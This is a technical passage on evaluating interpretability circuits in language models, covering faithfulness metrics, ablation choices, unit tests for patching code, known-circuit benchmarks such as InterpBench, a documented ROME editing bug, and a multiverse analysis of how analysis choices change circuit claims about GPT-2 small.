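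Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means because it gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely responds. It also matches how discovery methods usually work, since averaging edge scores over prompts amounts to explaining the summed behaviour. They concede that a method could instead weight each prompt's metric by the inverse of the model's change, which would match the mean of ratios.

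The ratio of means is the better headline figure, but it lets errors cancel. In the example above, a shortfall of 0.4 and an overshoot of 0.3 leave a net error of only 0.1. Adding up the sizes of the errors prevents this:

```python
def summarise(q_full, q_circuit):      # changes in metric, one per prompt
    return {
        "ratio_of_means": q_circuit.mean() / q_full.mean(),
        "relative_error": (q_circuit - q_full).abs().sum()
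                          / q_full.abs().sum(),
        "model_wrong_way": (q_full <= 0).float().mean(),
    }
```

For the two prompts, the relative error is 0.7/4.1, or 17%, although the ratio of means is within 3% of a perfect score.

### One published circuit under different ablations

Miller and colleagues showed how much the choice of ablation matters. They list six decisions that define a test of a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use, which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two made all six decisions the same way.

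They then rescored the IOI circuit, whose original score was 87%, while varying the method:

| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Replace with values from one corrupted prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of using the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
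| Use only sentences where the giver is named first | Higher than where the giver is named second |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |

The drop from using a single corrupted prompt was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.

The replacement values and the number of corrupted prompts probably affect the result for the same reason. Resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value from one other prompt, is the same as using an average over a single prompt. That prompt's activations may carry a signal for the particular names in it, and averaging over more prompts weakens that signal. The original study averaged over only about seven sentences per template, so a larger reference set might have raised its 87%.

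Some of the choices have a right answer. The IOI study described its circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described this way should be tested on those edges and positions. The circuit's median score on that version of the test was well over 100%, so it clearly fails to match the model on the test that best fits the published hypothesis.

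Other choices, such as the type of ablation, depend on the research question. GPT-2 has to determine that a name comes next before it can select the right one. Zero ablation removes the information used in both steps, so a circuit needs the components for both to score well. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name.

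The result also depends on the direction of the test, even though both directions measure how closely the output resembles the full model's. Researchers can ablate everything outside the circuit during a clean run, so that information from the clean prompt reaches the output only through the circuit. They can instead start from a corrupted run and restore clean values inside the circuit, but the restored components then also send clean information along edges that are not in the circuit.

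Miller and colleagues found that the ablation method affected scores beyond IOI, in a circuit that a small four-layer model uses to complete variable names in Python documentation. With edge ablation, this circuit scored much better when they replaced activations with averages than with values from a single corrupted prompt. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions gave low scores, which suggests that the model does significant computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

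In this study, the apparent mistakes of three discovery methods on the small compiled models disappeared once the reference circuit and the search assumed the same kind of ablation. Seth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, which is slightly different from what its text supports.

### Extra edges in source-level scoring

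A similar mismatch can arise when a search selects edges but the evaluation keeps whole components. Suppose ACDC selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. In edge-level scoring, that edge carries the clean activation and the other 49 carry corrupted values, whereas in source-level scoring all 50 carry clean values because the circuit includes at least one of the head's edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on their word-copying task. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model they tested and by 85 points in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The extra accuracy came from edges that the search had rejected.

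Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the 85-point figure on the core of edges shared by the circuits for all five word-frequency conditions. This core is incomplete by construction, and in the largest model its edge-level accuracy was only about 0.12. The full circuits for that model averaged 0.88, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points to their average. Source-level scoring can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly complete, but the typical inflation for a finished circuit may be much smaller.

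Keeping extra edges doesn't always raise the score. In tests by Miller and colleagues, the IOI circuit had a larger logit difference when they kept only its edges than when they kept whole nodes, probably because some of the extra edges carry signals against the right answer. Researchers therefore have to run the edge-level test rather than correct for a mismatch by assuming that node-level scores are too generous.

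Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the size of their effects depended heavily on the ablation method. In the largest model, they added the edges found in only one condition's circuit to the shared core and tested the resulting circuit on that condition. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points under resample ablation, 14 points under mean ablation and 0.4 points under zero ablation.

Their conclusion depended somewhat on the ablation method, though less than these numbers did. The added edges helped the other conditions 97% as much as their own under resample ablation and 66% as much under mean ablation, although the difference between own and other conditions under mean ablation was not statistically significant. The core alone had close to zero accuracy under mean ablation, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

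### MIB's standard metrics

The MIB benchmark fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare discovery methods. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. With activations from a corrupted prompt, the fully ablated model gives the same output as it would on that prompt, so the formula agrees with the one Wu and colleagues use.

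Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task, while others want every component that affects it, including those that hurt. MIB has a metric for each. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

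The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with faithfulness, even above 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and penalises a faithfulness of 1.2 as much as one of 0.8. A method that leaves out IOI's negative heads could therefore do well on CPR and badly on CMD. Mueller and colleagues don't bound either metric, because nobody knows the best and worst possible values for a realistic network and a bound would lose information.

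Faithfulness is measured at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and the points are joined with straight lines. This discourages reporting only the most flattering size, but it gives very little weight to small circuits, since circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area. A method that recovered nothing until every edge was present would have a CMD of 0.749 under this rule, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

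If every circuit with up to 1% of the edges recovered nothing and every circuit with at least 2% were perfect, the CMD would be 0.014, which is better than any method's score in the benchmark's results for IOI on GPT-2 small. One percent of that model is about 325 edges, and many researchers hope for smaller circuits. Anyone who needs a compact circuit therefore needs the faithfulness curve as well as the area.

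Circuit size also needs a common definition. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and if a circuit includes only some of a component's neurons, they count those edges in proportion to the share of neurons included. This largely removes the unfair advantage of source-level scoring, because keeping a whole component adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size. Methods that select whole components did poorly under this rule.

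MIB's circuit evaluations all ablate with activations from a fixed corrupted prompt, which favors methods that use the same ablation when searching for circuits. For IOI on GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted prompts and 0.28 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the evaluation.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model with a known circuit, where the version with averages had a slightly higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.73). Exact activation patching had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, which is worse than chance. They gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of this. Even so, the two scores measure different things, and a good CMD does not guarantee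 that a method has found the right edges.

### What a written definition has to fix

A definition is complete when another person can write the metric code from it and get the same number. For an IOI study, it might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Token position | The logits at the last real token, "to", ignoring padding |
| Answer tokens | The recipient's name minus the giver's name, each with a leading space |
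| Ablation | All edges outside the circuit, at every token position |
| Reference data | Averages within each template over 50 corrupted prompts, none of which use the evaluation names |
| Direction | Clean run, with corrupted averages patched in; for KL divergence, the full model comes first |
| Normalisation | Subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference from numerator and denominator; no clamping |
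| Order of averaging | Average over prompts, then divide; report the relative error as well |
| Failed prompts | Keep them, and report how often the full model prefers the wrong name |

The entry for failed prompts is easy to forget. If the full model and the circuit both score the wrong name 0.5 higher than the right one, the circuit has faithfully reproduced the model's mistake. If such prompts are dropped, the metric measures only how well the circuit explains the model's successes. That can be reasonable, and in its tests of methods for finding concepts inside a layer, MIB drops every example the model gets wrong.

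How many prompts this filter removes depends on how well the model does the task. GPT-2 small completes 92% of MIB's IOI prompts correctly, so the filter would remove few of them. But it answers only 6% of the benchmark's questions about colours correctly, so about 3 of the 50 public test questions would remain. Researchers who filter should choose prompts using only the full model's answers, because dropping the prompts on which the circuit fails would remove the errors that faithfulness is supposed to measure. They should also report how many prompts they removed.

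## Unit tests for metric and patching code

A precise metric definition only helps if the code implements it. Unit tests automatically check that a function returns a known right answer, but nobody knows in advance what score a new circuit should get. Tests can instead check properties that hold whatever the model has learned. For example, a circuit that contains every edge must reproduce the full model, so if it scores 0.93 instead of 1, the code is wrong.

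### Properties that hold for any model

The first tests need no model, because a metric only processes logits:

```python
import torch
from torch.testing import assert_close

def test_logit_difference():
    logits = torch.tensor([[5.0, 2.0, 9.0]])             # Mary, John, "the"
    mary, john = torch.tensor([0]), torch.tensor([1])
    d = logit_diff(logits, mary, john)
    assert_close(d, torch.tensor([3.0]))                 # worked out by hand
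    assert_close(logit_diff(logits, john, mary), -d)     # swap the answers
    assert_close(logit_diff(logits + 7, mary, john), d)  # add a constant

def test_kl():
    p = torch.tensor([[0.5, 0.5]]).log()
    q = torch.tensor([[0.9, 0.1]]).log()
    assert_close(kl(p, p), torch.tensor([0.0]))
    assert_close(kl(p, q), torch.tensor([0.5108]), atol=1e-4, rtol=0)
```

Patching tests need a model, but a tiny one is enough. Patching code usually uses hooks, which are functions that attach to part of the network and can replace that part's output each time it runs. In the tests below, `clean` and `corrupted` are lists of prompts that vary in length. `run_circuit` keeps the listed edges, patches all the others with corrupted values, and returns the logits at each prompt's last non-padding token.

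```python
def same(a, b):
    assert_close(a, b, atol=1e-3, rtol=0)

def test_full_and_empty_circuit():
    same(run_circuit(model, clean, corrupted, all_edges), model(clean))
    same(run_circuit(model, clean, corrupted, set()), model(corrupted))

def test_patch_residual_stream():       # all positions, before layer 1
    own, other = residual(model, clean, 1), residual(model, corrupted, 1)
    same(patch(model, clean, 1, own), model(clean))
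    same(patch(model, clean, 1, other), model(corrupted))

def test_batch_matches_single():
    together = run_circuit(model, clean, corrupted, some_edges)
    for i in range(len(clean)):
        alone = run_circuit(model, clean[i:i+1], corrupted[i:i+1], some_edges)
        same(together[i:i+1], alone)

def test_hooks_removed():
    before = model(clean)
    run_circuit(model, clean, corrupted, set())
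    same(model(clean), before)
```

Each property rules out some bugs and misses others:

| Property | A bug it catches | A bug it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The full circuit gives the clean output and the empty circuit gives the corrupted output | An inverted edge list | Edges stored in the wrong order |
| Patching a run with its own activations changes nothing | Writing to the wrong head or position | A patch that never takes effect |
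| Swapping the answers flips the sign | Taking the absolute value | John minus Mary throughout |
| Adding a constant to all logits changes nothing | Reporting Mary's logit alone | Looking up "Mary" without its leading space |
| The KL divergence of a distribution from itself is 0 | Computing cross-entropy instead | Reversed arguments, or dividing by the vocabulary size |
| Batched and single prompts agree | Reading the prediction after a padding symbol | Any error that affects both equally |
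| A clean run is the same before and after patching | Hooks left in place | Hooks left in place only after a crash |

Most of the gaps need a second test. A patching function that does nothing passes the self-patching test, so `test_patch_residual_stream` also inserts the corrupted residual stream. Everything after that point depends only on the residual stream, so the output must match the corrupted run's output. In the KL test, comparing the result with the hand-computed value of 0.5108 catches both bugs that the zero test misses. Reversing the arguments gives 0.368, and dividing by the two-word vocabulary size gives 0.255.

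The test of full and empty circuits compares logits instead of faithfulness scores for a similar reason. Some code computes the baseline for normalised faithfulness by running the empty circuit, so the empty circuit scores 0 even if the patching is broken. An ordinary run on the corrupted prompt provides an independent value for comparison.

The batch test is useful only if the prompts differ in length, because prompts of equal length need no padding. The test for leftover hooks should also cover a run that fails halfway. Researchers often interrupt a notebook cell, and if the code doesn't remove its hooks when that happens, every later "clean" run in that session is partly ablated. Removing the hooks in a `finally` block prevents this.

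Some inputs have no valid score, and the code should not return one for them. If the clean and corrupted prompts produce the same logit difference, normalised faithfulness divides by zero. CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, marks such scores as invalid. It does the same when the corrupted prompt favours the right answer more than the clean prompt does. The library also checks a dataset before the search starts, including whether each answer is a single token, whether paired prompts have the same number of tokens, and whether the model gets the task right often enough to study.

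### Hand-computed and brute-force answers

A good test of attribution patching code uses a metric that is linear in the activations, because the scores should then equal the exact patching effects. Suppose the metric is $3a - 2b$, with activations $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ on the corrupted one. The metric is 4 on the clean prompt. Patching $a$ lowers it to −2, a drop of 6, and patching $b$ lowers it to 2, a drop of 2. Edge attribution patching must return exactly 6 and 2. Code that subtracts the activations in the wrong order returns −6 and −2.

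A nonlinear metric can test the gradient averaging in EAP-IG. Suppose the metric is $a^2$, with $a = 3$ on the clean prompt and $a = 1$ on the corrupted one. The exact drop is 8. Plain EAP gives 12, because it multiplies the change of 2 by the clean gradient of 6. With five steps, the formula from Seth and colleagues gives 8.8, because it includes the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end. The version from Wu and colleagues includes the corrupted end but not the clean end, and gives 7.2. Both are correct, since they approach 8 as the number of steps grows, but a test with a fixed number of steps has to specify which version it expects. Code that mistakenly reuses the clean gradient at every step gives 12 for any number of steps.

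A good way to test a shortcut formula is to compare it with a brute-force calculation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used a formula for how often two analyses of the same model reach different conclusions, and tested it on random cases against code that compared every pair. Suppose three of five analyses attribute a behaviour to early layers and two attribute it to late layers. Six of the ten pairs disagree, so the correct rate is 0.6. The formula $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.4^2)$ looks plausible but gives 0.48, because it also pairs each analysis with itself.

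Mahale's repository contains 343 tests. A separate script recomputes the main results from the raw data in 36 checks, and another compares every number in the manuscript with the stored results. This comparison catches copying errors, which tests of the code can't detect.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

A unit test can check whether code builds the graph of GPT-2 small correctly by comparing its number of edges with the known count. In each of the 12 blocks, the MLP comes after the 12 attention heads, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs.

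If the blocks are numbered from 0, there are $1 + 13b$ sources before block $b$: the embedding and 13 components from each earlier block. Each of the 12 heads has an edge from every source to each of its three inputs. The MLP reads from the same sources and from the 12 heads in its own block. The output reads from the embedding and all 156 components.

$$\underbrace{\sum_{b=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13b)}_{31{,}320} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{b=0}^{11} (13+13b)}_{1{,}014} \;+\; \underbrace{157}_{\text{output}} \;=\; 32{,}491$$

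Mahale checked the total both with a formula of this kind and with the library that built the graph. As a test, it takes a few lines:

```python
def expected_edges(layers, heads):
    before = [1 + b * (heads + 1) for b in range(layers)]
    return {"attention": sum(3 * heads * n for n in before),
            "mlp": sum(n + heads for n in before),
            "output": 1 + layers * (heads + 1)}

def test_edge_count():
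    expected = {"attention": 31320, "mlp": 1014, "output": 157}
    assert expected_edges(12, 12) == expected
    assert count_edges_by_target(build_graph("gpt2")) == expected
```

Checking the three subtotals separately helps locate an error. For example, the attention subtotal is 10,440 edges if the graph gives each head only one input, and the MLP subtotal is 870 edges if the graph omits the connections from heads to the MLP in their own block.

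Both numbers could be correct. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a block run in parallel, so the MLP can't read from those heads. With one input per head, the total is 10,440 + 870 + 157 = 11,467, which matches the number of edges in the Pythia-160m graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues searched. Edge counts for different models or tools are therefore comparable only if head inputs are counted the same way.

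A graph can have the right number of edges and still connect the wrong components. A model with one layer and two heads has only 13 edges, which a person can list by hand and compare with the program's list. Those edges have only 8,192 subsets, so a test can run each one through both `run_circuit` and a slow, simple implementation that computes one component at a time. Comparing the outputs catches edges stored in the wrong order, which the tests of the full and empty circuits miss.

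### Test suites in interpretability libraries

Researchers can compare TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing activations, with an independent implementation. By default, version 3 keeps the original weights from Hugging Face, the site that distributes most open models, and according to the TransformerLens project, its logits and activations match those of the Hugging Face version. Researchers can check this for any supported model by running both versions on the same prompt.

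TransformerLens' *Tests*, the project's rules for contributors, distinguishes quick unit tests (most of which load no model) from tests of a few components together and tests of whole models. The test setup sets the random seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch to 42. Many tests share one loaded copy of GPT-2, which contributors must not change because the change would affect every later test in the session. They also must not mark a failing test as an expected failure to get past the automatic checks, even if the bug is old.

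On Apple computers, the library uses the CPU unless the user explicitly allows the graphics processor, which can produce wrong numbers without raising an error.

TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide asks for unit tests with every new feature and recommends using very small models, since GPT-2 is slow on the machines that run the tests. The project also runs the examples in its documentation as tests, which keeps them from going out of date.

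Even so, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that the tests execute only 66% of the file that defines `HookedTransformer`, the library's older main class, which its maintainers now plan to remove. Coverage can also overstate how well code is tested, because it counts every line that a test runs, even if nothing checks the result. Researchers who use a library's less common options should therefore write a few tests of their own.

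### Models with a known circuit

Unit tests check functions one at a time, but a pipeline of correct functions can still fail, for instance if one function returns scores in one order and the next reads them in another. The most direct test of a whole pipeline is to run it on a model whose circuit is known. Gupta and colleagues built INTERPBENCH, a collection of such models, for this purpose in 2024.

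For 85 of the 86 models in InterpBench, the researchers started from a short program that a compiler called Tracr turns into transformer weights. Compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained a new transformer to follow each one. During training, they patched the same component in both models, and the new model had to give the same output as the compiled one. They also patched components outside the intended circuit, and the output had to stay correct. Without this second requirement, these components sometimes affected the answer. They trained the 16 main models until both requirements held for every validation example.

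The remaining model performs IOI with a simplified circuit. It has six layers of four heads, and each step of the circuit occupies an entire layer. It can therefore show whether an IOI pipeline finds the right layers, but not the right heads.

A low score on a known circuit may come from a weak method rather than a bug. On the 16 main models, plain EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC. To check for a bug, the analyst can run a trusted implementation of the same method on the same model and compare the edge scores. A score far below chance is more informative because it can indicate a sign error. If the pipeline ranks edges by signed score, reversing every sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

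The ablation method must also suit the model. Components outside an INTERPBENCH circuit may add a constant to the output, because training penalised only changes in the output. Ablating with zeros would remove that constant, so a correct pipeline that does this could report low faithfulness for the true circuit.

Two projects extend the collection. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs. Only 8 of the resulting models passed the project's check, so even a model built to have a known circuit needs testing. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels to 84 circuits, linking each of 163 components to the program variable it computes. With these labels, a test can also check whether an analysis describes a component's function correctly.

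These models are best suited to finding bugs. Mueller and colleagues point out that the circuits are handwritten, so the tasks are relatively simple. A pipeline that fails on them needs fixing, but one that succeeds may still fail on a normally trained model. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a normally trained model.

### Random circuits and random weights

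On an ordinary model, the analyst can at least test whether a circuit scores higher than random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues compute how many standard deviations the circuit's score lies above the mean of the random scores. For circuits made of edges, the result depends heavily on how the code samples the random circuits.

Suppose it picks 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges uniformly, so that each edge is included with probability $p \approx 0.0062$. Information about the clean prompt reaches the output only along an unbroken path of included edges. In each of the 12 blocks, a path can skip the block, go through a head by one of 36 inputs, go through the MLP, or go through a head and then the MLP. A last edge leads to the output. The expected number of complete paths is therefore about

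$$p\,(1 + 37p + 36p^2)^{12} \approx 0.07$$

At least 93% of these random circuits have no complete path and behave exactly like the empty circuit. Almost any circuit that does something will beat them by a huge margin, so beating them is little evidence of quality. Random sets of whole components don't have this problem, because each head and MLP connects directly to both the embedding and the output. For edges, a better method, used in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), is to add random paths from the embedding to the output until the circuit is large enough.

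A second baseline replaces the model's weights with random ones, which TransformerLens supports. The untrained model should choose correctly between "Mary" and "John" about half the time, if each name is the right answer equally often. If measured accuracy is 90%, the right answer is probably leaking into the computation.

An untrained model still computes some function of its input, and a circuit can closely reproduce that function even though the function is meaningless, so high faithfulness on the untrained model wouldn't indicate a bug. This baseline is more useful for testing interpretations. If heads in the untrained model also meet the analysis's criterion for "copying the remaining name", the criterion is too loose.

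### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues developed formal tests of whether a circuit has the properties that researchers usually claim for it. They checked these tests on two compiled models with known circuits before drawing conclusions about circuits that people had found by hand. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. With the tolerance they used, the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
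- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new edges.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found by hand, the one for induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three.

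Code for the equivalence test can easily go wrong. A perfect circuit ties with the model on every prompt, so a program that counts how often the circuit wins gets 0% and rejects it. Running the test with the full model as its own circuit would reveal this bug. The test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is too high by 3 on half the prompts and too low by 3 on the rest would pass, while one that is always too low by 0.001 would fail.

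A circuit passes each of the three strict tests when the data do not contradict the ideal, so a bad circuit may pass if a study uses few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

In their more flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit fails. For the sufficiency test, they drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, so it is far better than chance, although it failed the strict tests.

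The results also show that correct code can fail a unit test requiring that removing more edges never improves faithfulness. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed with little effect, but faithfulness moved both up and down as edges were removed, which the researchers link to the negative heads. With corrupted replacement values, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the whole model.

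### Two documented defects

Mahale found the first defect while testing many combinations of settings in the library released with the study by Miller and colleagues. The library documents seven discovery objectives, the quantities whose gradients determine the edge scores. One objective crashed the program in all 220 configurations that used it, because the code computed a mean squared error between decimal numbers and a target stored as integers. Mahale did not fix the defect because the library itself was under study.

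A test that runs every documented option once would have found it:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("objective", OBJECTIVES)
def test_objective_runs(objective):
    scores = discover(tiny_model, two_prompt_pairs, objective)
    assert scores.isfinite().all() and scores.abs().sum() > 0
```

The second assertion also catches an option that runs but returns only zeros. Data-type faults of this kind are common. TransformerLens has fixed similar ones in its attention code and added a test for half-precision numbers. These faults do limited harm when they crash the program, because researchers don't publish results from crashed runs.

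The second defect was more serious because the code kept running. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes a fact stored in a language model by adding a correction to one weight matrix $W$. It represents the subject of the fact by a vector $k$, the key, and the new fact by a vector $v$. According to the published equation, the correction is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

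where $C$ is a fixed matrix computed from many other keys. The key is an average over several versions of the prompt, each with different random text in front. Researchers had noticed that a single edit sometimes ruined the whole model, which might then repeat one word endlessly.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapse to the code. For the $k$ in $v - Wk$ and the final $k$ in the denominator, the program used the key of the prompt without any added text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency. The correct denominator is always positive, but a product of two different keys can come close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits, so the corrections were hundreds of times too large.

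| GPT-2 XL | Worst perplexity after an edit that caused collapse |
|---|---|
| Before any edit | 68.77 |
| Published code | 26,084.66 |
| Same key throughout | 70.71 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower values are better.

The bug was hard to see in standard evaluations. Across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the overall editing score was 89.35 with the published code and 89.18 with the corrected code. The difference became obvious only when the researchers made 5,000 edits to the same model one after another. On GPT-J (six billion parameters), the score was 57.53 with the published code and 80.20 with the corrected code.

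A short unit test would have caught this bug. Multiplying the equation out shows that the edited matrix must map the key exactly to the new value, so the test should check that $(W + \Delta)k = v$. The faulty code fails this test for the averaged key but passes it for the bare prompt's key, because the two wrong terms cancel there. The edited model therefore still gave the new fact when asked with the original prompt, which is the first thing most people would check. The test has to use different vectors for the two keys, since the bug disappears when they are equal.

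Correcting the code to match the published equation did not fully solve the problem, because the equation was unsuitable for the facts that had triggered the collapses. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these facts had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, and these models represent the first token very differently from later ones. After Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, GPT-2 XL no longer collapsed, but only 5.19% of the edits in those cases succeeded. The edit now used a key from prompts with added text, while the evaluation used the bare prompt. When the researchers also put random text in front of the evaluation prompts, all of the edits succeeded.

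Tests of circuit code have the same limit, because they only show that a program matches its definition. Source-level scoring keeps everything a selected component sends out, so it is the wrong metric for a claim about individual edges. It still passes every property test in the table above, because the full and empty circuits are the same under source-level and edge-level scoring. A brute-force comparison would reveal the problem only if the person who wrote the slow version meant to score individual edges.

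## Analysis choices that a seed does not control

Suppose two analysts study IOI in GPT-2 small with the same tested code, prompts and seed. The first replaces ablated activations with template averages and keeps the smallest circuit that preserves 80% of the logit difference. The second replaces them with activations from a single corrupted prompt and sets a limit on the KL divergence. Both can cite published work for every choice, and each gets the same results when rerunning their own script. Yet one may find a circuit of ten edges in the late layers and the other a circuit of thousands of edges across the whole model.

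Analysts sometimes make such choices without noticing. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. They listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each model. The two lists overlapped heavily when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but much less when they broke ties at random.

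For example, suppose two models each have three high-scoring heads, with none in common, and all their other heads tie at zero. If the rule for breaking ties fills the rest of the top ten with the lowest-numbered heads, it picks the same seven in both models. The Jaccard index is then 7/13, or 0.54, even though the models have no high-scoring heads in common.

### Multiverse analysis and pre-registration

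In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility in analysis lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. A researcher who runs only one analysis still has this problem if different data would have led her to make different choices. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a methods guide for several disciplines, uses Gelman and Loken's term "invisible multiplicity" for this, because researchers rarely correct for comparisons they never ran.

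In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list the defensible options at each decision, run every combination and report all the outcomes, as mucollective's *A discussion on branches in the multiverse* explains. This shows how the answers vary but not which one is right. Jessica Hullman's *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026) asks how much readers would learn from these analyses if an AI agent could build one for every paper, which she considers already basically possible.

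Pre-registration restricts analysis choices by having researchers write down the question, data, metrics and decision rules before they see any results. This separates tests of a prediction from exploration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces the practice from clinical trials and psychology to a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where reviewers judged protocols before any results existed.

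*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes pre-registration more necessary, since researchers can keep trying configurations until one works and readers never see the others. It is responding to a quoted passage from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in pre-registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument applies well to attribution patching, where trying another configuration may take only minutes.

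An analysis plan doesn't fix a bad metric, and its date needs some proof. Authors can set the date of a git commit to anything, so they should submit the plan to a public registry, or at least send it to a colleague, before the analysis starts.

### 15,840 specifications of one analysis

Mahale combined the two practices in a preprint dated 12 August 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and a circuit might seem a natural way to do so. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible statements about how GPT-2 small performs IOI.

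The design varied seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation. Five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted prompts and can each be combined with four kinds of corruption. The other two don't use them, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Crossing these with seven discovery objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds gives 1,540 searches. Each search yields 12 specifications, one for each pairing of four metrics with three thresholds, which makes 18,480 in total. Every search that used one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications.

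A rule then set each circuit's size, between 10 and 10,000 edges, based on the metric and the threshold. For 8,279 specifications, no circuit qualified, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

A deterministic program turned circuits into claims. For the main result, a claim consisted of the part of the model that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common claims were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%).

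The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims. If $N$ specifications give claims and $n_c$ of them give claim $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here is a small example with six specifications, three for each of two metrics:

| Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|
| early | late |
| early | late |
| early | early |

Four claims are "early" and two are "late", so the sum is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. Dividing by 6 × 5 = 30 gives a flip rate of 1 − 14/30, or 53%. If the analysts agree on a metric in advance, the rate counts only pairs within a column. Two of those six pairs flip, both under metric B, so the rate falls to 33%.

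In Mahale's data, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 88.9% for nine possible claims. The same calculation shows how much it would help to fix each choice:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate once fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
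| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Fixing the seed, which determined the prompts, lowered the rate by only 0.0009. When two analysts differ in everything else, sharing a seed hardly helps them agree. This result does not show that two analysts who differ only in their seed would always agree.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

Circuit size accounts for more of the disagreement than any of the seven choices. The flip rate fell to 27.5% when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and to 27.1% when the comparison also removed the size class from the claim.

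That last figure mixes very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, probably because they include nearly every component. Mahale's rates for each size imply that two smaller circuits of equal size still led to different claims about 45% of the time, with the size class included.

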